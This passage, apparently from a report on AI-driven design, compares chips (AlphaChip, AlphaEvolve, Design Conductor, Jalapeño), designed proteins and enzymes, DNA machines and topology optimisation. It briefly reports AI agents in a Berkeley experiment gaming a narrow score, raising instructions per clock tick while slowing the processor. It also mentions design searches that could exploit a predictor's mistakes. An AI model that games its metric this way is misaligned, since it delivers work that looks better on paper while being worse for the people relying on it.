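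| Step | What happens | When software took over |
|---|---|---|
| Logic description | Engineers define what each circuit does on every tick of the clock | From 2023, in small designs |
| Synthesis | The description becomes a list of logic gates and their connections | Late 1980s and early 1990s |
| Placement | Each gate gets a position on the chip | 1970s and 1980s, except for the largest blocks |
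| Routing | Wires connect the gates | 1970s and 1980s |
| Verification | Engineers look for errors at every stage, using simulations and proofs | Simulation in the 1970s, some proofs in the 1990s; people still plan most tests |

The silicon compilers that Drexler cited in 1986 tried to do most of this at once. In 1979 Dave Johannsen, a student at Caltech, wrote Bristle Blocks, a program that assembled the layout of a simple processor from a short description. A company called Silicon Compilers used the same approach to design a chip for the MicroVAX I, a small computer of the mid-1980s. The approach suited regular structures, such as memories and arithmetic units, better than irregular control logic. The industry later divided the work between synthesis programs and separate programs for placement and routing, but Drexler was right that computers would soon do this part of the job.

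Automation made engineers far more productive, but chip companies used the gain to build bigger chips, and projects did not get shorter. Intel's 386 processor of 1985 had 275,000 transistors, and Nvidia's Blackwell of 2024 has 208 billion, about 750,000 times as many. Bringing a leading-edge chip to market takes 18 to 36 months and a team of hundreds, according to *Design Conductor* (Krishna, Krishna and Chin, 2026). Sunil Shenoy, a former head of engineering at Intel, recalls in Wallstreetcn's *一颗完全由AI设计的芯片，全球首款！* that a chip needed only one or two engineers when he started forty years ago.

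In the early 2020s, the main chip design software companies added machine learning to their tools. These tools try many settings for placement and routing and learn from earlier runs, and by 2024 customers had used them on hundreds of chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Silicon is starting to design silicon*. Engineers still set the goals, ran the tools and decided what to try next. *The Dawn of Agentic EDA* (2025), a survey of the field, distinguishes these tools from agents that can operate them.

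### The dispute over AlphaChip

In 2020 people still did much of the work of placing macros, the largest blocks on a chip. A chip may have hundreds of these ready-made blocks, such as memories. Their positions largely determine how long the wires are, and long wires make a chip slower and waste power.

In *Chip Placement with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) and a 2021 *Nature* paper, Google researchers described a program that lays out chips automatically. They claimed that in under six hours it produced layouts as good as or better than those of human experts, who could take months. The program places macros on a grid one at a time. Conventional software then adds the small gates, and the program receives a score based on estimated wire length and crowding. The researchers reported that practice on some chips made the program faster and better on others.

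Outsiders had trouble checking this. Markov (2023), in *The False Dawn*, objected that the *Nature* paper left out most of its inputs and some critical steps. He reviewed two independent evaluations and concluded that the method did worse than human designers, commercial software and simulated annealing. Simulated annealing, which IBM researchers published in 1983, starts from an arbitrary arrangement, tries small random changes, and accepts fewer and fewer of the changes that make the arrangement worse.

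Andrew Kahng's group at the University of California, San Diego, ran one evaluation of Google's chip-layout agent. Azalia Mirhoseini and Anna Goldie, the *Nature* paper's lead authors, objected that the group had not pre-trained the agent on other chips, as Communications of the ACM reported. The San Diego researchers objected that the paper did not mention Google's use of commercial software to prepare a starting layout, which may have given the agent an advantage. Google's side replied that any method needs such a step, according to Slashdot's *Google's Claims of Super-Human AI Chip Layout Back Under the Microscope*.

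In September 2024 Goldie and Mirhoseini named the method AlphaChip and released a pre-trained version (*How AlphaChip transformed computer chip design*). Two months later *That Chip Has Sailed* (Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean, 2024) called the scepticism unfounded. The San Diego group then tested the pre-trained version and reported the results in a revised edition of *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (2023). Even after extra training on each test chip, AlphaChip did worse than simulated annealing and needed far more computing. One of those chips had 532 macros, which answers the defence that Google uses AlphaChip on blocks with more than 500.

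The matter was still unsettled in 2026. No direct comparison on Google's own chips is possible because the company keeps the data private, according to Wikipedia's *AlphaChip (controversy)*. Google said in 2024 that it had used AlphaChip in three generations of its AI chip, the TPU. This shows that the layouts are good enough to manufacture, but not that another method would have done worse. Placement by reinforcement learning is still an active field, and *How Can Reinforcement Learning Achieve Expert-level Placement?* (2026) criticises AlphaChip for learning slowly from its trials. The team behind AlphaChip now runs a chip-design company, Ricursive, which investors valued at $4 billion, according to Huxiu's *RSI 的新闭环* (2026).

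The critics have the better case on the public evidence, but the dispute is about which program places macros best, and AlphaChip's strongest rival is four decades old. Google said in its *Nature* paper that AlphaChip could save thousands of hours of human effort per chip generation, according to Data Center Dynamics. Even ten thousand hours, about five years of work for one engineer, would be a small part of a project that employs hundreds of people for two years or more.

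### AlphaEvolve

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, announced in May 2025, works on code instead of layouts. A person first gives it instructions, a piece of working code to start from, and an evaluator, a program that scores any new version. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) describes the loop that follows:

- AlphaEvolve takes earlier programs from its database and puts them into prompts.
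- Language models propose changes to the code.
- The evaluator compiles, runs and scores each new version.
- The best correct versions go back into the database, along with some variety so that the search does not get stuck on one idea.

*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) notes that the loop mimics natural selection. It therefore resembles EURISKO's loop, but uses language models instead of hand-written heuristics.

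In one of the first results, AlphaEvolve removed some unnecessary bits from the Verilog for a TPU arithmetic circuit that engineers had already optimised heavily. According to Google DeepMind (2025), the new version had to pass checks that it still computed the same results before Google put it into an upcoming chip. AlphaEvolve also found a scheduling rule that recovers on average 0.7 per cent of Google's computing capacity worldwide.

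AlphaEvolve's work on training was a small case of computers speeding up their own improvement. It sped up one kernel, a short program that multiplies large matrices on the chip, by 23 per cent. This cut the training time of Google's Gemini models by 1 per cent, so the kernel must have taken up only about a twentieth of that time. It also made another kernel, for a step called attention, up to 32.5 per cent faster. DeepMind said that optimising a kernel now took days of automated experiments instead of weeks of expert work.

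A year later AlphaEvolve had become a regular tool for designing TPUs, according to Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026). In two days it found better rules for what a cache, a small fast memory, should discard, while earlier work of this kind had taken people months. Schrödinger, a chemistry software company, used it to make learned potentials about four times faster to train and run, which helps with the molecular simulations that an assembler's designers would need. All of Google's cloud customers have been able to buy AlphaEvolve since July 2026, according to an update to Vuskovic and Nawalgaria's *AlphaEvolve on Google Cloud* (2025).

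In these reports, a company describes its own successes without saying how many attempts failed. In each case, a computer could score a candidate design quickly, and people had already decided what counted as better.

### From a written specification to a processor

In March 2026 Verkor, a start-up, reported that its agent Design Conductor had produced a complete processor layout from a 219-word document in 12 hours. The processor, VerCore, is simple and handles instructions in order. Its layout measures 70 micrometres on each side without the caches. The agent wrote a design proposal, reviewed it, wrote the Verilog and compared the processor's behaviour step by step with a trusted simulator's. When timing reports showed that some circuits were too slow, it redesigned them. Krishna and colleagues report a final clock speed of 1.48 GHz, below the 1.6 GHz they had asked for.

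Nobody has manufactured VerCore, as Kundu points out in *An AI agent just designed a complete RISC-V CPU from scratch*. Its clock speed is calculated with an academic design kit that imitates a 7-nanometre process. By Verkor's own comparison, VerCore performs about as well as a cheap laptop processor from 2011.

The 219 words also contained a good deal of expertise. They specified a five-stage design and a limit on the average number of clock ticks per instruction. Without that limit, the agent sometimes produced a much slower processor. The agent also made beginner's mistakes, once reasoning that fewer lines of Verilog would mean a faster circuit, as if the lines ran one after another. It corrected that error after seeing timing reports, but Krishna and colleagues still thought experienced architects would have to guide such systems.

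Newer models needed less guidance. In *Design Conductor 2.0* (Krishna, Krishna and Chin, 2026), the agent started from a research paper on compressing a language model's working memory, existing software for the method and about a page of instructions. In 80 hours it designed VerTQ, an accelerator with 5,129 arithmetic units. The design is for an FPGA, a chip whose owner can rewire its circuits after manufacture. Verkor did not have enough computers to simulate VerTQ on long inputs, so it tested the full model only on very short ones.

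Two human architects wrote the specification for Redwood, an AI accelerator, and the start-up Architect Labs says its system produced and verified all the logic in under two weeks. Redwood runs language models on an FPGA, but the claim that it beats Nvidia's Jetson Orin Nano is based on a projection. iXBT's *ИИ сам спроектировал чип для ИИ* (2026) reports that the FPGA version produced 12.1 text fragments per second, against 28 for the Nvidia board. The company projects 49 for a manufactured chip, about what the same design would produce with a clock four times as fast. Architect Labs is preparing a version for manufacture, which will test the projection.

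The most informative experiment comes from Berkeley. In *From Seed to BLOOM*, Cui, Hermida-Rivera and colleagues (2026) used agents to improve BOOM, an open-source processor that researchers had developed for more than a decade. Each agent studied detailed records of where the processor lost time, proposed a change, then wrote and tested it. The agents found some subtle faults. For example, separate parts of a cache labelled their requests with the same number, so the memory answered them one at a time instead of together. In less than a month, the agents made the processor 2.34 times as fast on a standard set of test programs, because it completed 85 per cent more instructions per clock tick and its clock could run 27 per cent faster.

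At first the researchers scored designs only on instructions per clock tick. The agents raised that number by 74 per cent, but they also made the slowest chain of logic, which limits the clock speed, 2.5 times longer, so the processor would have run about 30 per cent slower than the original. Once the researchers added clock speed to the score, the agents fixed the slowdown.

The agents could measure timing only with an open design kit for an old 130-nanometre process, because factories keep their modern kits secret. When the researchers checked the final design on a commercial 16-nanometre process, its slowest chain was about 14 per cent longer than the original's. Combined with the 85 per cent gain, this implies a processor about 1.6 times as fast, not 2.34. That is still a large improvement for a month's run, but the lower figure shows that chip designers depend on measurements too, and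 an agent with the right kit might have done better.

| Design | Starting point | Run time | Clock speed | Human help | Manufactured? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VerCore | 219-word specification | 12 hours | 1.48 GHz, calculated | Wrote the specification and stopped the run | No |
| VerTQ | Research paper, software and a page of instructions | 80 hours | 125 MHz for an FPGA | Wrote the instructions | No |
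| Redwood | Specification by two architects | Under 2 weeks | 250 MHz on an FPGA | Wrote the specification | Not yet |
| BLOOM | Existing BOOM processor | Under a month | 88 MHz at 130 nm, calculated | Spent months building the system and changed its goal during the run | No |

People did a similar share of the work in *LLM Agent-Based Design of RISC-V CPUs with FPGA-in-the-Loop Evaluation* (2026). A person set the goals, suggested broad directions, approved the work and decided when to stop, while LLM agents wrote and tested the processor.

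At least one processor with automatically generated logic has been manufactured. In 2023 researchers at the Chinese Academy of Sciences reported that their program had generated a processor's logic in about five hours from examples of inputs and correct outputs. The chip ran Linux about as fast as an Intel 486 from the early 1990s.

### Jalapeño

No agent has yet designed a competitive commercial chip by itself. The best example of AI helping people design one is Jalapeño, OpenAI's chip for running language models. OpenAI (2026) says the chip went from initial design to tape-out in nine months, with help from Broadcom and from OpenAI's own models, which sped up "parts of the design and optimization process". A leading-edge chip usually takes two or three years to get that far, according to HotHardware's *OpenAI And Broadcom Reveal Jalapeño AI Chip*.

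The nine-month figure depends on when the count starts. Shan, Xie and Nanos (2026), in *OpenAI Jalapeño*, date the start of design work to mid-2024 and count about 16 months from the first hiring to the tape-out in November 2025. That is still fast, but OpenAI also had a great deal of money, a strong team and an experienced partner, so nobody can say how many months the AI saved.

AI's contribution to the circuits is easier to measure. Tom's Hardware reports that AI-assisted versions of three arithmetic blocks improved on human designs by 10 to 56 per cent, and that the chip's two main types of computing unit became 8 and 10 per cent smaller. People remained responsible for the architecture. AI has also helped program the finished chip. OpenAI's *Jalapeño’s first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026) reports that AI-written code for selected parts of one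 model ran 1.5 to 1.8 times faster than its experts' code.

### If design took no time

OpenAI's chip taped out in November 2025, and by late August 2026 its engineers had had working chips for only about three months. Manufacturing had therefore taken about six months, which is normal. In 2021 the Semiconductor Industry Association put the time to process an advanced wafer at 14 to 20 weeks, with about six more for packaging and testing. A wafer goes through hundreds of steps in sequence, and adding machines does not shorten the sequence for any one wafer.

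OpenAI plans to start using Jalapeño by the end of 2026, about 13 months after tape-out. If other chips need the same 13 months, instant design would have the following effect:

| Time from start to tape-out | Tape-out to first use | Total now | Total with instant design | Times faster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 months (Jalapeño, by OpenAI's count) | 13 months | 22 months | 13 months | 1.7 |
| 16 months (Jalapeño, by Shan and colleagues' count) | 13 months | 29 months | 13 months | 2.2 |
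| 18 months (usual minimum) | 13 months | 31 months | 13 months | 2.4 |
| 36 months (usual maximum) | 13 months | 49 months | 13 months | 3.8 |

So with instant design, a new chip would arrive about two to four times sooner, however many engineer-years of design went into it. Measured to the end of 2027, around when most of Jalapeño's production is due, instant design would have made that project about 1.6 times as fast.

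The table counts verification as part of design, which is generous. Krishna and colleagues cite estimates that verification takes over half of the spending on a chip. An error in a finished chip is very expensive. In 1994 Intel set aside $475 million because five missing entries in a lookup table made its Pentium processor get some divisions wrong. If verification took half of the time before tape-out and did not get any faster, instant design would make the 18-month and 36-month projects only about 1.4 and 1.6 times as fast overall. This is a rough guide, since engineers verify and design at the same time, and verification's share of spending may differ from its share of time.

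AI speeds up some verification. Design Conductor wrote its own tests, including 918,000 test cases for a single adder. But running tests takes a long time. In the Berkeley project, each round of improvement took 41 hours, mostly for simulation and other checks. The full set of test programs has 30 trillion instructions, which would take about 95 years on a software simulator running 10,000 instructions per second. The researchers ran them on FPGAs emulating the processor, which would take about five weeks at ten million instructions per second. The real processor, at 1 GHz, would finish in about four hours.

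Verification is easier to speed up than manufacturing because more computers can run more tests at once. Human checking is harder to speed up. Verkor found that human review had become the main bottleneck, and its only suggestion was that designers think through the important constraints beforehand. It predicts that teams with such agents will reach tape-out in three to six months, even for the most complex chips. Adding the 13 months that follow tape-out would bring the total to 16 to 19 months.

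Many chip designs also go to the factory more than once. In a 2024 survey by Siemens and Wilson Research, only about 14 per cent of projects got a chip they could ship from the first version. OpenAI's second version of Jalapeño was already in the factory in August 2026 and should do about 25 per cent more work per watt. If a second version adds six months of manufacturing and three of testing, better design that made it unnecessary would save nine months, but the chip would still have to be manufactured at least once.

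Companies already develop overlapping generations of chips so they can get new ones more often. OpenAI says its second-generation chip is deep in development and work on a third has begun, although the first is not yet in service. The drawback is that engineers make many decisions about the next chip before they can measure the previous one.

A new design can be loaded onto an existing FPGA without manufacturing a new chip. Architect Labs says it can change Redwood's specification and have a new version running on an FPGA in under 48 hours. But the FPGA version runs at a quarter of the clock rate the company hopes to get from a manufactured chip.

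## How well do computers design proteins and other molecules?

Software designs proteins better than any other kind of molecule. Programs can now design proteins that stick to a chosen target so reliably that a laboratory often has to test only a few dozen candidates. A laboratory can make and test a new protein in about two weeks, while a factory needs months to make a new chip. Drexler proposed in 1981 to build the first molecular machines from proteins, but nobody has designed a protein that can build other things on instruction. Designed enzymes also still tend to be slower than natural ones.

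### From a shape to a protein

A protein's chain of amino acids folds into a particular shape, which largely determines what the protein can do. With 20 standard amino acids, a chain of only 100 has about 10¹³⁰ possible sequences, far too many to try. Designers therefore choose a shape first and then look for a sequence that folds into it:

- The designer specifies a task, such as sticking to one patch on the surface of a virus.
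- A program generates a backbone, the path of the chain through space, without yet deciding which amino acids to use.
- Another program proposes sequences that should fold into that backbone.
- A structure predictor such as AlphaFold works out the shape of each sequence independently, and the designer keeps those that match the plan.
- A supplier makes DNA that encodes the remaining designs, cells use it to make the proteins, and the laboratory tests them.

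RFdiffusion, from David Baker's laboratory at the University of Washington, generates protein backbones from random noise, much as image generators make pictures. Its makers took measured protein structures, moved the parts out of place at random, and trained a neural network to put them back. To design a new protein, the network starts with a random cloud of amino acids around the target and moves them a little at a time until they form a plausible chain. Another program, ProteinMPNN, usually proposes the sequences.

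The latest version, RFdiffusion3, moves individual atoms, which helps when a protein has to fit around a drug or a strand of DNA. Butcher, Krishna and colleagues (2025), in *De novo Design of All-atom Biomolecular Interactions with RFdiffusion3*, report that it runs about ten times as fast as its predecessor. When the protein only needed a stable shape, they tried eight sequences per backbone, and 98 per cent of the backbones had at least one sequence that AlphaFold 3 predicted would fold to within 0.15 nanometres of the design. When the protein also had to bind DNA, only about 9 per cent passed a looser check.

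BindCraft, another program from 2025, starts instead with a random sequence and uses AlphaFold 2 to predict how that chain would sit against the target. As *Tools For Building Artificial Biological Nanostructures* explains, BindCraft then works backwards through AlphaFold's calculation to find changes to the sequence that would raise the prediction's confidence score. This search could exploit AlphaFold's mistakes, as EURISKO exploited a loophole in its game, so BindCraft also uses ProteinMPNN and Rosetta, an older physics-based program.

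Computers discard most designs before anyone makes them. *Sequence and structural determinants of efficacious de novo chimeric antigen receptors* describes a search for proteins that stick to a marker on blood cancer cells. The researchers generated 20,000 to 30,000 structures with RFdiffusion and used BindCraft to produce 1,000 to 2,000 designs that passed its filters. Tamarind Bio gives each BindCraft job eight hours by default and warns in *Generate De Novo Binders* that some targets never yield a suitable design.

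*Analysing open-source protein folding models for nanobody binding prediction* reports that filtering can raise the hit rate, the share of designs that work in the laboratory, by up to ten times. But in *Evaluating zero‐shot prediction of monomeric protein design success*, Garcia, Dixit and Rocklin (2026) tried three prediction programs on 614 proteins that earlier designers had made and tested, and found the programs only moderately good at telling the successes from the failures. A laboratory with a million times more computing could generate many more candidates, but it would still have to choose among them with the same imperfect programs.

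### Binders and antibodies

A binder is a protein that sticks to one particular molecule. Chemists describe its strength by the dissociation constant K_D, the concentration at which it occupies half of its targets:

share of targets occupied = C ÷ (C + K_D)

where C is the concentration of free binder. At a concentration of 10 nanomolar, a binder with a K_D of 1 nanomolar occupies 91 per cent of its targets, and one with a K_D of 3,500 nanomolar occupies about 0.3 per cent. A hit rate therefore says little unless it comes with a strength. *BoltzGen*, which describes another design program, reports a test in which 7 of 29 short chains bound their target, but the strongest had a K_D of 3,500 nanomolar. Of the five DNA-binding proteins that Butcher and colleagues tested, one worked, and it was weaker still.

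Older methods joined simple, compact shapes to the target in Rosetta and then adjusted the sequence. *Design Trade-Offs between Target Binding and Self-Association* reports that their hit rates were generally below 1 per cent, and below 0.01 per cent for some targets. A laboratory must test about 300 designs to have a 95 per cent chance of at least one hit at a 1 per cent rate, and about 30,000 at 0.01 per cent. RFdiffusion raised the rate to a little under 20 per cent, according to *Extracellular Peptide-Ligand Dimerization Actuator Receptor Design*. BindCraft averaged 46 per cent, according to Princeton University's lecture slides *One-shot design of functional protein binders with BindCraft* (2026), so five designs would give the same chance of a hit for a typical target.

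Antibodies are harder to design because they bind their targets with flexible loops. The start-up Chai Discovery tested its Chai-2 model on two antibody formats and on small proteins, and DeepMind tested small proteins designed by its AlphaProteo system.

| Program | Type of binder | Designs that worked | Targets with at least one hit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rosetta methods, before about 2022 | Small proteins | Usually under 1% | Varied |
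| AlphaProteo, 2024 | Small proteins | 9% to 88%, depending on the target | 7 of 8 |
| BindCraft, 2025 | Small proteins | 46% on average | 12 of 12 |
| Chai-2, 2025 | Small proteins | 75 of 111 (68%) | 5 of 5 |
| Chai-2, 2025 | Single-chain antibodies | 68 of 496 (14%) | 21 of 43 |
| Chai-2, 2025 | Nanobodies (very small antibodies) | 41 of 205 (20%) | 10 of 18 |
| BoltzGen, 2025 | Nanobodies | At most 15 tested per target | 6 of 9 |
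| BoltzGen, 2025 | Small proteins | At most 15 tested per target | 6 of 9 |

The makers of each program chose their own targets, so the rows don't give a fair comparison. Chai tested about 12 single-chain antibody designs per target. If each design had had the same 14 per cent chance of success, more than 80 per cent of the targets would have had a hit, but only 49 per cent did. Some targets must be much harder than others, and for those, making more designs of the same kind may not help.

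BoltzGen was deliberately tested on nine hard targets, which had no closely related protein in any measured structure of a bound pair. It still found strong binders, in the nanomolar range, for six of them. An outside group had mixed results using BindCraft to design peptides, which are much shorter chains than the program was intended for. *Evaluating BindCraft for Generative Design of High-Affinity Peptides* reports good binders for two cancer-related sites but none for PD-1 or PD-L1, two proteins that many cancer drugs target.

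By spring 2026, RFdiffusion and related tools had produced working binders for more than 200 proteins. In many cases, the difficult question is now which molecule to bind and what good binding it would do. But a binder only has to hold on to its target, which is the easiest function to design into a machine part.

### Designed enzymes

An enzyme has to hold its target and also change it. The speed of one enzyme molecule is approximately

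reactions per second = k_cat × S ÷ (K_M + S)

where S is the concentration of the starting material, k_cat is the top speed, and K_M is the concentration at which the enzyme runs at half that speed. When the starting material is scarce, the speed depends on k_cat ÷ K_M, which biochemists call catalytic efficiency. The median natural enzyme has a k_cat of about 10 per second and an efficiency of about 100,000 per molar per second.

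Designers often practise on the Kemp elimination, a simple reaction that opens a ring in a small molecule. No natural enzyme is known to have evolved for it, so designers have none to copy. In the first attempt, published in 2008, 8 of 59 designs showed any activity, according to *Recent advances in rational approaches for enzyme engineering*. To get faster enzymes, researchers turned to directed evolution, in which they made many random mutants, kept the best and repeated. Seventeen rounds of this raised the rate of a later design, HG3, from 0.68 reactions per second to 700. *Use of an Improved Matching Algorithm to Select Scaffolds for Enzyme Design* notes that the evolved enzyme's active site looked much like the one its designers had been aiming for, but that computation alone had not found it.

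The main difficulty is precision. Moving a catalytic group by a few hundredths of a nanometre can slow an enzyme by orders of magnitude. An enzyme's active site may therefore need more accuracy than the tenth of a nanometre that Drexler required of his assemblers.

*Complete computational design of high-efficiency Kemp elimination enzymes* (2025), by Listov, Vos and colleagues, showed how much computational design had improved. The team combined fragments of natural proteins into thousands of new backbones and used Rosetta to search millions of possible active sites. Of the 73 designs they tested, 66 dissolved properly but only three worked, all slowly. They then recalculated the active sites of the best two and tested 18 new versions. The fastest reached 2.9 reactions per second, and its measured active site matched the design to within 0.07 nanometres. Changing an amino acid in it that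 all earlier designers had considered essential raised the speed to 30 per second.

In *Computational enzyme design by catalytic motif scaffolding*, Braun, Tripp and colleagues (2025) had a much better hit rate with a different reaction, the retro-aldol reaction, which splits a molecule by breaking a carbon–carbon bond. They took four catalytic amino acids from an enzyme that earlier researchers had evolved in the laboratory and used RFdiffusion to build new proteins around them. Of the 35 designs, 32 were active. The fastest catalyzed one reaction every 28 seconds, which is about 280 times slower than the median natural enzyme but about five million times faster than the uncatalyzed reaction.

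| Enzyme | Tested | Active | Best k_cat, per second | Best efficiency, per molar per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First Kemp designs, 2008 | 59 | 8 | Below 1 | 163 |
| Listov and colleagues, first round | 73 | 3 | Below 1 | 210 |
| Listov and colleagues, second round | 18 | 9 much improved | 2.9 | 12,700 |
| The same enzyme after one further change | – | – | 30 | Over 100,000 |
| Braun and colleagues | 35 | 32 | 0.036 | 290 |
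| Butcher and colleagues | 190 | 35 | – | 3,557 |
| HG3 after 17 rounds of evolution | – | – | 700 | 230,000 |
| Median natural enzyme | – | – | 10 | 100,000 |

Butcher and colleagues made enzymes that split esters, a common type of molecule, but tested them on an ester that splits unusually easily. Researchers in the field often choose it, partly because the products glow and are easy to measure. This choice also makes the results look better than they would on a useful chemical.

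Enzymes for reactions with several steps need more checking, because a design that fits the first step may block the next. *Computational design of serine hydrolases* (Lauko, 2025) used a neural network to predict how the active site would behave at every step. According to Chemistry World, the team generated close to 1,000 designs, and the best had activity comparable to natural protein-cutting enzymes. *Computational design of metallohydrolases* (2026) described ester-splitting enzymes built around a zinc atom, and the best was about half as efficient as the median natural enzyme. One of the researchers told Chemistry World that these enzymes were within the natural range.

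The most ambitious result of the year is an enzyme with two zinc atoms that removes phosphate groups, a reaction that barely happens without a catalyst. *Zero-shot design of a de novo metalloenzyme* (El Nesr, Dürr and colleagues, 2026) describes how a program that breeds and selects candidates was used to design it. The paper reports an efficiency up to 3 × 10¹³ times the uncatalysed rate. That is comparable to natural enzymes that catalyse the same reaction. The active site resembles nothing known in nature, according to Rosetta Commons' *A Zero-Shot Approach to de novo Metalloenzyme Design* (2026). The paper describing the design is a preprint, and one successful enzyme does not show how often the method succeeds.

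Newly designed enzymes are generally still less efficient than natural ones, as the review *Bridging Algorithms and Biocatalysis* says. Directed evolution also remains useful. In *Design-Evolution Synergy Enables New-to-Nature Enzyme Chemistry* (October 2026), Li, Zhang and colleagues combined it with computer design to make enzymes that attach nitrogen to carbon in a way no natural enzyme does. The group included Frances Arnold, who won a Nobel Prize for directed evolution.

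The fastest Kemp enzyme designed without laboratory evolution catalyzes 30 reactions per second. If Drexler's assembler placed 30 atoms per second, it would take just over a year to copy itself, instead of 17 minutes.

### Switches, walkers and DNA machines

Machines also need parts that move. Designers have made hinge proteins that switch between two shapes when a particular peptide binds, and protein rings that assemble around an axle. Heat can turn the rings, but only at random, because nothing drives them in one direction.

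In July 2026, *Clocked stepping of an artificial protein walker along a DNA track* reported an artificial protein that walks along DNA when signals from outside trigger its steps. By contrast, kinesin, the natural protein that hauls cargo inside cells, takes up to 200 steps per second on its own, as *If Anyone Builds It* points out. Each step is 8 nanometres long, so at full speed kinesin covers 1,600 nanometres per second.

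DNA is easier to design with than protein because its strands pair by simple rules. In DNA origami, about 200 short strands fold one long strand into a planned shape. The shapes are precise but often incomplete. When Maximilian Strauss and colleagues counted the short strands in finished origami in 2018, they found that the chance of a strand being present ranged from 48 per cent at the edges to 95 per cent in the middle. Even if all 200 reached 95 per cent, only about one copy in 28,000 would have every strand. Most origami tolerates a few missing strands, but a machine with a critical part at the edge might not.

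Researchers have built several moving machines from DNA:

- In 2018 a group in Munich made a 25-nanometre arm on a plate 55 nanometres square. An electric field swung it to a chosen position within milliseconds.
- In 2022 another Munich group reported a rotary motor that an alternating electric field could turn up to about 250 times a minute. The natural motor that makes a cell's fuel can turn more than 100 times a second.
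- A DNA-coated ball can roll for hundreds of micrometres at tens of nanometres per second, according to *On-Demand Photoactivation of DNA-Based Motor Motion*. It is roughly 20 to 80 times slower than kinesin and destroys its track as it goes.

A programmable assembler would have to read an instruction, pick up the right building block, hold it in the right place and bond it there, and then do something different on the next instruction. Each designed enzyme makes or breaks only one kind of bond. The DNA arm can move a load between positions, but it makes no bonds, and the field swings every arm in the dish the same way. The arm's parts are also coarse, since a DNA double helix is 2 nanometres thick, about 13 times the length of a carbon–carbon bond.

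The nearest thing to a molecular builder was designed by hand. In 2013 chemists in David Leigh's group in Manchester made a ring that moved along a molecular thread, collected three amino acids in order and joined them. The ring took about 12 hours to add each amino acid, while a human ribosome adds two per second. The thread fixed the order of the amino acids, and the ring used up the thread as it moved along.

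The ribosome inserts about one wrong amino acid in every 1,000 to 10,000. This error rate is thousands of times higher than the one in 25 million that Phoenix thought a self-copying assembler could tolerate. Cells survive because they destroy faulty proteins and make new ones.

If Anyone Builds It argues that ribosomes already offer a route to stronger machines, because they make proteins that help build bone and wood. It also argues that evolution would not have produced a general-purpose arm for placing atoms, because half an arm is useless, whereas an engineer doesn't need the arm to be useful until it is finished. This is a good reason not to treat the arm's absence from nature as evidence that it is impossible. Designers have taken a small step in this direction with proteins that start the growth of calcium carbonate or zinc oxide crystals. But these proteins only give the crystal a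 surface to grow on, and the atoms then assemble without being individually placed.

A protein arm would also be soft. The forces that hold a folded protein together are at most a tenth as strong as the bonds in diamond. If the arm in the earlier example of thermal shaking were a tenth as stiff, its tool would stray too far from the target about 30 per cent of the time, instead of six times in a million. Enzymes avoid this problem by surrounding their targets in a close-fitting pocket. Each new reaction needs a new pocket, so an assembler made of protein might need a set of designed enzymes instead of one arm.

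### Two weeks per design round

In Chai's antibody tests, one round of design took two weeks. The computing took one day, and most of the remaining time went to ordering the DNA, making the antibodies and measuring whether they bound. The longest wait is usually for the DNA to arrive, which often takes about a week. Cells can make a small protein in a day or two, and a machine can measure binding in hours.

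If the computing took no time, the round would still last 13 days, so it would be only about 8 per cent faster. A month would contain two rounds either way. People already do little of the computing work. *ProteinMCP* describes an AI agent that set up, ran and analysed a batch of 50 nanobody designs, although nobody made the nanobodies in that demonstration.

A round takes this long even though protein designers already have a kind of assembler. Bacteria copy themselves in as little as 20 minutes, and their ribosomes build whatever protein the DNA specifies. Designers still have to write the instructions and test the product. Drexler's assemblers would require the same two jobs, so a factory that builds in minutes might still need days for each round unless its owners could do both jobs as quickly.

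Better calculation saves the most time by making some rounds unnecessary. At two weeks each, the 17 rounds of evolution that produced the fastest Kemp enzyme would take about eight months. Listov and colleagues' two rounds and the change that followed would take about six weeks. Their enzyme is 23 times slower than the fastest one but still faster than the median natural enzyme.

This is also the best argument for Drexler's protein route. At two weeks each, the ten successive prototypes in the earlier example would take about five months instead of ten years. But two weeks is the time for a single protein and a simple test, and each round could take much longer for a machine with many parts.

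## How well do computers design machines and structures?

Computers design single parts well but whole machines poorly. When a person specifies exactly what a bracket or an antenna must do, software can sometimes shape it better than an engineer would. In 2026 general AI models began to produce usable parts from written descriptions, but they still make many mistakes where parts have to fit together.

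Simulators are good, at least for parts made of familiar metals. A program can usually predict how far a steel bracket will bend to within a few per cent. It is much worse at predicting when the bracket will crack, because that depends on hidden flaws in the metal.

### Topology optimisation

Topology optimisation works out which parts of a block of material are useful and removes the rest. The engineer gives the software a space to fill, the points that hold the part in place, the loads on it and a weight limit. The software divides the space into small cells and calculates how the part bends. It then thins the cells that add little stiffness, thickens those that add a lot, and repeats, often a hundred times or more.

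Left alone, this would produce many half-full cells, which are hard to make from solid metal. So the software treats them as weaker than they would be:

stiffness of a cell = ρ³ × stiffness of solid material

where ρ is the fraction of the cell that is full. A half-full cell weighs half as much as a solid one but counts for only an eighth of the stiffness. That is poor value, so the calculation pushes nearly every cell towards full or empty. The finished part often looks like a bone.

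In 2017 Niels Aage and colleagues at the Technical University of Denmark applied the method to the inside of an airliner's wing, using 1.1 billion cells. The calculation took thousands of processors several days. They estimated that their design would be 2 to 5 per cent lighter than existing wings and save 40 to 200 tonnes of fuel per aircraft per year. Human designers using older methods had therefore already come within 5 per cent of its weight. Nobody could manufacture the new wing, because its internal walls and struts were too intricate.

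The method also optimises only for the loads on the engineer's list. If the list leaves out the weight of a mechanic who will stand on the bracket, the software will remove the metal needed to support him.

### NASA's evolved antenna

Topology optimisation relies on calculating which small changes to a design will help. Evolutionary search, the method EURISKO used, needs only a score for each design, so it suits problems such as radio antenna design, where a small change can have a large and unpredictable effect.

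Automated design's best-known success in engineering is an antenna for Space Technology 5, a NASA mission of three small satellites launched in March 2006. The antenna had to cover a wide range of directions and a wide band of frequencies with a circularly polarised wave, one whose electric field rotates as it travels. Meeting all these requirements with one small antenna is hard.

*Human-competitive evolved antennas* (Lohn, Hornby and Linden, 2008) describes a rare fair test of automated design, because a separate group was designing an antenna for the same mission by traditional methods. Lohn's team used two programs that bred and selected antennas in a simulator. One program described each antenna as a list of numbers, and the other as a branching set of instructions for building its arms. The winning antennas from both were shaped like bent paper clips.

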